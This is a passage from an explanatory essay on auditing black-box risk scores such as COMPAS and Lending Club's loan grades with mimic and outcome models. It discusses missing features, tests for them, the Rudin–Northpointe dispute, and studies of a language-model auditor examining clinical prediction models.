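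The second explanation is that the designers of COMPAS may have deliberately kept the formula simple for extreme values. Above age 70, for example, the sample is small and outcomes vary a lot, so a designer might sensibly avoid fitting every fluctuation.

The third is that COMPAS may have a very different form from a GAM. When Tan and colleagues included pairs of features, they found that very young age interacted strongly with sex, charge degree and length of stay. They suggest that if COMPAS cannot represent such combinations, it may have to assign low risk to all very young defendants. This is hard to accept, because a formula without interactions, fitted to these outcomes, would still tend to follow the average for the age group, which is high in the audit data.

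The last explanation is that COMPAS uses features that are missing from the audit data and interact with the recorded ones. For race, this is the most plausible of the four explanations and the one Tan and colleagues can test.

### Lending Club

The published Lending Club result concerns a pair of features, the year of the loan and home ownership. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raises the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime housing crisis, than for later loans. The mimic model shows the same pattern much more weakly. The pair contributes up to 0.2 log-odds in the outcome model, enough to raise a 15 percent risk of default to about 18 percent.

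Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club updated its scoring model conservatively, responding to changes in the economy with some delay. The company says it refreshes its models periodically. But the outcome model learns from defaults that had not yet happened when Lending Club graded the loans, so a gap of this kind is expected even without a delay. Even a lender that updated its model every day could not have known in 2007 how mortgage holders would fare in the crisis. To measure a delay, an auditor would have to train an outcome model for each year using only the defaults known by then.

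The early manuscript had different Lending Club findings. Tan and colleagues reported that the scoring model probably didn't use income or the purpose of the loan, because both curves were essentially flat in the mimic model. Both were useful in the outcome model, where small business loans had the highest risk and wedding loans the lowest. They guessed that the company ignored income because applicants report it themselves and can easily lie. The models also differed for applicants with very good credit. A FICO score (a widely used credit score) near 800 meant very low risk in the outcome model, while in the mimic model the risk was nearly the same at 750 and 800.

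The published paper omits these findings, and there is good reason to distrust them. The manuscript used the loan's interest rate as a feature. A lender normally sets the rate according to the grade, so the rate contains most of the information the mimic model is trained to predict. The interest rate curve was twice as steep in the mimic model as in the outcome model. With the rate available, income and loan purpose add little to the mimic model's predictions, even if Lending Club relied on both to decide the grade.

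This is the same problem as with neighbourhood and race, and it limits what we can conclude from the Chicago check. In Chicago, a flat curve correctly identified an unused feature, but a flat curve is much weaker evidence when the data include a feature derived from the score. An auditor should remove such features, as Tan and colleagues did with the payment records, and then check whether the curves for income and loan purpose are still flat.

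## Missing features and how far to trust the result

### How closely the mimic models fit

The comparison between the two models depends first on fidelity, which is how closely the mimic model reproduces the risk score on records outside its training data. Tan and colleagues measure it by the root mean squared error, roughly the size of a typical miss. For COMPAS, the GAM's error was 2.01 points on the scale from 1 to 10. Other kinds of model did not do much better, with errors of 2.11 for linear regression, 2.00 for a GAM with pairs of features and 2.02 for a random forest.

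*Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models* gives the standard deviation of the COMPAS scores as 2.8, which is the error an auditor would make by predicting the average score for everybody. An error of 2.0 leaves (2.0/2.8)² = 0.51 of the variance unexplained, so the recorded features account for only about half of the variation in the score.

The mimic model's error of 2.0 is large for a score that a computer calculates from fixed inputs. Rudin and colleagues point out that COMPAS scores should contain no noise apart from typing errors, and rounding to whole numbers would produce an error of only about 0.3. Sample size also explains little of the error. Tan and colleagues found another 3,000 people with scores but no recorded outcomes, and adding them to the training data lowered the error only to 1.98. Cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. A random forest, which can represent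 almost any pattern, also predicted the scores poorly, so the most likely explanation is that the audit data lack features that COMPAS uses.

The GAM falls short on the Chicago score for a different reason. Its error was 17.2 points on a scale from 0 to 500, compared with 14.0 for a random forest. The Chicago file reportedly contains every input, so much of the GAM's error must come from its form, which can't represent complicated combinations of features.

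The earlier manuscript reports a much better fit for Lending Club, with an error of 0.23 against a standard deviation of 1.4, so the mimic model explained about 97 percent of the variance. But much of that fit may come from the loan's interest rate, which predicts the grade almost exactly. Fidelity is a useful warning when it is low, but even a close fit doesn't prove that the curves are right.

### The test for missing features

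Tan and colleagues also propose a statistical test for missing features that uses the errors of both models. Suppose COMPAS uses an answer about drug use that the audit data lack, and drug use also predicts arrest. The mimic model will then mispredict drug users' scores, and the outcome model will mispredict their arrests. Because both models mispredict for the same people, their errors should be positively correlated. The auditor can run the test with any pair of models, transparent or not.

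The table gives 95 percent intervals for three measures of the correlation between the errors. Pearson's correlation shows how close the relation is to a straight line, and the other two compare only the order of the errors.

| Risk score | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Lending Club | 0.00 to 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
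| Stop-and-Frisk | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.01 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
| Chicago | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

Only COMPAS has correlations clearly above zero. Two of the Chicago intervals also exclude zero, but with almost 400,000 records this can happen even when the correlation is trivial, so Tan and colleagues reasonably treat it as little evidence of a missing feature. The first COMPAS interval is probably a little too narrow. With 6,172 people, sampling error alone would give a range of about 0.09 to 0.14, which is still well above zero.

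A result near zero does not rule out a missing feature. If a missing feature affects the score but does not predict the outcome, leaving it out does not make the outcome model less accurate, so we would not expect the errors to correlate. An auditor would particularly want to find such a feature, because a score could pass the test while penalising people for something that is irrelevant to reoffending and more common in one racial group.

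The test can also miss features that do predict the outcome, depending on how the auditor measures error. Tan and colleagues don't define their error metric, though their notation suggests an unsigned one, which records the size of an error but not its direction. In an invented example, half the people have a feature that is missing from the audit data and uncorrelated with anything in it. The feature adds 2 points to the score and raises the outcome rate from 0.3 to 0.5.

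The mimic model's best prediction is a score halfway between the two groups, which is 1 point too low for people with the feature and 1 point too high for the rest. The outcome model predicts 0.4 for everybody. With signed errors, the two models' errors have a covariance of 0.1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.49, so their correlation is about 0.20. With unsigned errors, the mimic model is off by 1 point for everyone, so its errors don't vary and the test can't detect the missing feature.

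If 80 percent of people had the feature, the unsigned test would be misleading. The mimic model would miss their scores by only 0.4 and everyone else's by 1.6, while the outcome model's errors would be slightly larger for the people with the feature. The test looks for a positive correlation, but the unsigned errors would correlate at −0.16, while the signed errors would correlate at 0.16.

Unsigned errors can also correlate when no features are missing. Low-risk people are easy for both models to predict, because few of them are arrested and their scores cannot fall below 1. An auditor should therefore use signed errors. A simple alternative is to add the risk score to the outcome model and check whether the model predicts better on new records. If it does, the score contains information about the outcome that the recorded features lack.

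In the example, a feature worth 2 points raised the outcome rate by two thirds but produced a correlation of only 0.20, because chance determines much of whether any one person is arrested. The COMPAS correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 can therefore come from leaving out an important feature.

The company's own documentation supports that reading. As Rudin and colleagues describe it, the general COMPAS score combines age, age at first arrest and three subscales, which summarise 26 questionnaire items on criminal involvement, work and education, and substance abuse. Even after adding probation records from the county clerk to ProPublica's data, Rudin and colleagues could reconstruct only four of the 26 items, those on criminal involvement. Of the features in Tan and colleagues' COMPAS data, only age and the number of priors clearly match any of the documented inputs.

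### When recorded features stand in for missing ones

Rudin and colleagues argue that the analysis is invalid with so many features missing, though they think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right form of model, since the documentation describes COMPAS as a sum. If age is correlated with answers the auditor has not seen, the mimic model will use age as a substitute for them. Its age curve then combines the effect of age on the COMPAS score with the effect of the missing answers.

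The two teams' age curves differ as this would predict. Rudin and colleagues' reconstructed curve is highest for the youngest defendants, and age alone gives an 18-year-old about 1.4 more raw points than a 50-year-old. The mimic model, however, assigns low risk at 18 and 19. For a separate COMPAS score that predicts violent offences, the reconstructed curve is steepest below age 22.

Both curves could be accurate, because they describe different things. The mimic model estimates the average score of 18-year-olds with a given set of recorded features, while Rudin and colleagues estimate how many points the formula adds for being 18. The unseen answers could explain the difference between the curves, as could the faults in ProPublica's data at these ages.

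The reconstruction reads the age term off the lowest raw score at each age. It assumes that COMPAS is a sum of separate terms and that only the two age terms can lower the score. It also assumes that, at most ages, the data include someone whose first arrest was the current one and who has the lowest possible value on every subscale, so that the lowest score at that age reflects age alone. Rudin and colleagues found people who met these conditions in the records they had, but they could not check the subscales on work, education and substance abuse.

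Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age term from the raw score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Adding race lowered the linear model's error from 0.573 to 0.562, in raw-score units. More flexible models improved by similarly small amounts. With boosted trees, for example, the error fell from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are held fixed.

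However, a small improvement in accuracy can correspond to a sizeable gap between groups. Going from 0.573 to 0.562 means that race explains about 0.0125 of the variance. If the two groups were equal in size and race were uncorrelated with the other features, that would correspond to a difference of about 0.22 raw points, equivalent to being four years younger on Rudin and colleagues' age curve. Race is correlated with the other features here, so the implied difference is larger. Their result is good evidence that COMPAS scores can be predicted about as well without race, but it doesn't show that the remaining difference by race is negligible.

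Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in the same journal. They objected that Rudin and colleagues had mistaken a "clearly informal description" in the practitioners' guide for a full technical account, and said that transformations of the variables were outside the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* and respond that the description was an equation. They took the reply as a sign that COMPAS may transform age nonlinearly, as they had conjectured.

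Jackson and Mendoza also noted that the models supposedly without age still included age at first arrest, which is closely related to it. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest alone and found none. They did revise their analysis after a third objection, that they had counted charges while COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, the relation between criminal history and the score, which they had earlier called weak, became somewhat clearer. So a feature can be partly missing even when the audit data contain a column with the right name.

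The company also disputes how much information COMPAS needs. equivant said in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a January 2018 reply to a different article, that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the 137 questionnaire items concern a defendant's needs. Six inputs may be compatible with the 26 items above if the company counts a whole subscale as one input, but outsiders can't verify either number against the formula.

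### What the outcome model corrects

Rudin and colleagues' objection applies to the mimic model on its own. Distill-and-Compare also has an outcome model, which lacks the same features, so its curves absorb their effects too. Subtracting one model's curves from the other's removes part of the distortion.

In an invented linear example, 60 percent of one racial group and 30 percent of another have an unrecorded feature, such as no steady job. The feature has a weight of 2 in the score and 1.5 in the outcome, in the same units, and neither the score nor the outcome depends directly on race. With race as the only recorded feature, the mimic model shows a race gap of 2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.60. The outcome model shows a gap of 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, so the two models differ by only 0.15.

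An auditor with only the mimic model might have concluded that the score penalises race by 0.60. The remaining 0.15 reflects a different but real fault. The score gives the unseen feature 0.5 more weight than the outcomes justify, which mostly harms the group in which the feature is more common. The difference between the models always equals the excess weight multiplied by the difference in how common the feature is between the groups, so it changes with the weights as follows.

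| Weight in the score | Weight in the outcome | Race gap, mimic model | Race gap, outcome model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the feature does not predict the outcome, so comparing against the outcome model removes none of the race gap. The missing-feature test cannot detect this case, so the auditor would see a large race gap and no sign that an unseen feature caused it.

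The subtraction also depends on converting the score to the right units. If the auditor's conversion factor were 20 percent too low, the mimic model's gap would shrink from 0.60 to 0.48, and the difference between the two models' gaps would shrink from 0.15 to 0.03. A smaller complication is that effects on the log-odds scale do not average exactly as they do in a linear model. If people without the feature had log-odds of −1, the outcome model's gap would be about 0.44 instead of 0.45.

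For COMPAS, missing questionnaire answers do not by themselves explain why the mimic model has a larger race gap than the outcome model. COMPAS would also have to give those answers more weight than re-arrests justify. An auditor can calculate how much more. A difference of 0.15 between the two models' race gaps requires an excess weight of 0.5 if the missing feature is 30 percentage points more common in one group, or 1.5 if it is 10 points more common.

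Some methods account for this uncertainty by reporting a range. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) sampled many causal models that had unobserved causes and were compatible with the COMPAS data, then reported the range that contained 95 percent of the answers. They reduced each variable to two values, such as whether a score was above 5. Their range for the direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score ran from a 24-percentage-point decrease to almost no change. This range is discouragingly wide, but the data may not support a narrower one.

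Their result for race is much more precise, but it is less informative than it seems. They found no direct or indirect effect of race and attributed a gap of 23 to 28 percentage points to unobserved common causes. They found no effect because their causal diagram, which they inferred from the data and some background assumptions, contains no path from race to the score. Since the diagram ruled out those paths in advance, the range simply surrounds the raw gap of 25 points.

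Rudin and colleagues point to another approach, in which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici consider every model that approximates COMPAS well and find the ones that depend most and least on race. An auditor could do the same with mimic models. If some equally faithful mimics had a flat race curve and others a steep one, the auditor could not tell from the data how steep the curve should be.

### What better access changes

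In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how missing features affect a simpler kind of audit. They trained models to predict recidivism among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and public health coverage among about 222,000 people in New York. They then simulated auditors who used incomplete data to estimate the gap between Black and white people in either predictions or error rates. The researchers removed the least important features first and repeated the experiment over 100 random splits of the data.

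When auditors had to run the model on the incomplete records, their estimates became unreliable once the recidivism data was missing five to seven minor features, or the health coverage data only two or three. The researchers also altered the recidivism data to contain a large racial disparity. When they removed six features from that version, fewer than 1 percent of the estimates fell within the range from the full data. The errors usually made the disparity look too small.

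These auditors measured overall gaps between groups, and missing features don't affect those gaps when the data include the model's predictions. Broward County's records include the COMPAS scores, so an auditor can compute the average gap between Black and white defendants without knowing any other feature. But when the auditor tries to hold other features fixed, as Distill-and-Compare does, a missing feature can make the race gap look too large or too small.

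Query access removes much of this difficulty. Age and employment may be correlated among real defendants, but the auditor can query the model about an employed 18-year-old and an unemployed one. To do this, the auditor must know which inputs the model uses and have permission to submit them.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how well an automated auditor could find flaws in such models. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a reversed risk factor or underestimated risk for one group of patients. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times. It could run calculations and obtain predictions but could not see inside the models.

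GPT-6 Astra wrote a surrogate for each model, which serves the same purpose as a mimic model. On average, these surrogates explained 97.6 percent of the variance in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9 percent for a simpler surrogate that an analyst fitted. The COMPAS mimic model explained about half. Much of that difference must come from access, since GPT-6 Astra had every input and could choose which cases to query. An owner who treats a formula as a trade secret also has a reason to refuse queries, since they can produce such close copies.

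GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. But it also reported many other problems, and 60 percent of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those described real features that were too small to pass, but 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. A script written with knowledge of the three types of flaw found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named those types, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find an unexpected kind of flaw.

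Seeing the model's internal numbers may add little to an audit. In an earlier experiment with simulated patients, Liu and Yang (*Computation, not weight access*, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a calculation tool and either a neural network's weights or only its predictions. GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and in all 12 with queries alone. An owner could therefore allow a useful audit without disclosing the formula.

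Queries still cannot show whether a pattern in the model holds for real people. In the stroke study, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the unflawed models that were not established risk factors. Only 11 percent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of features. Query access could replace the mimic model, but the auditor would still need recorded outcomes to judge whether the score weighs its inputs correctly.
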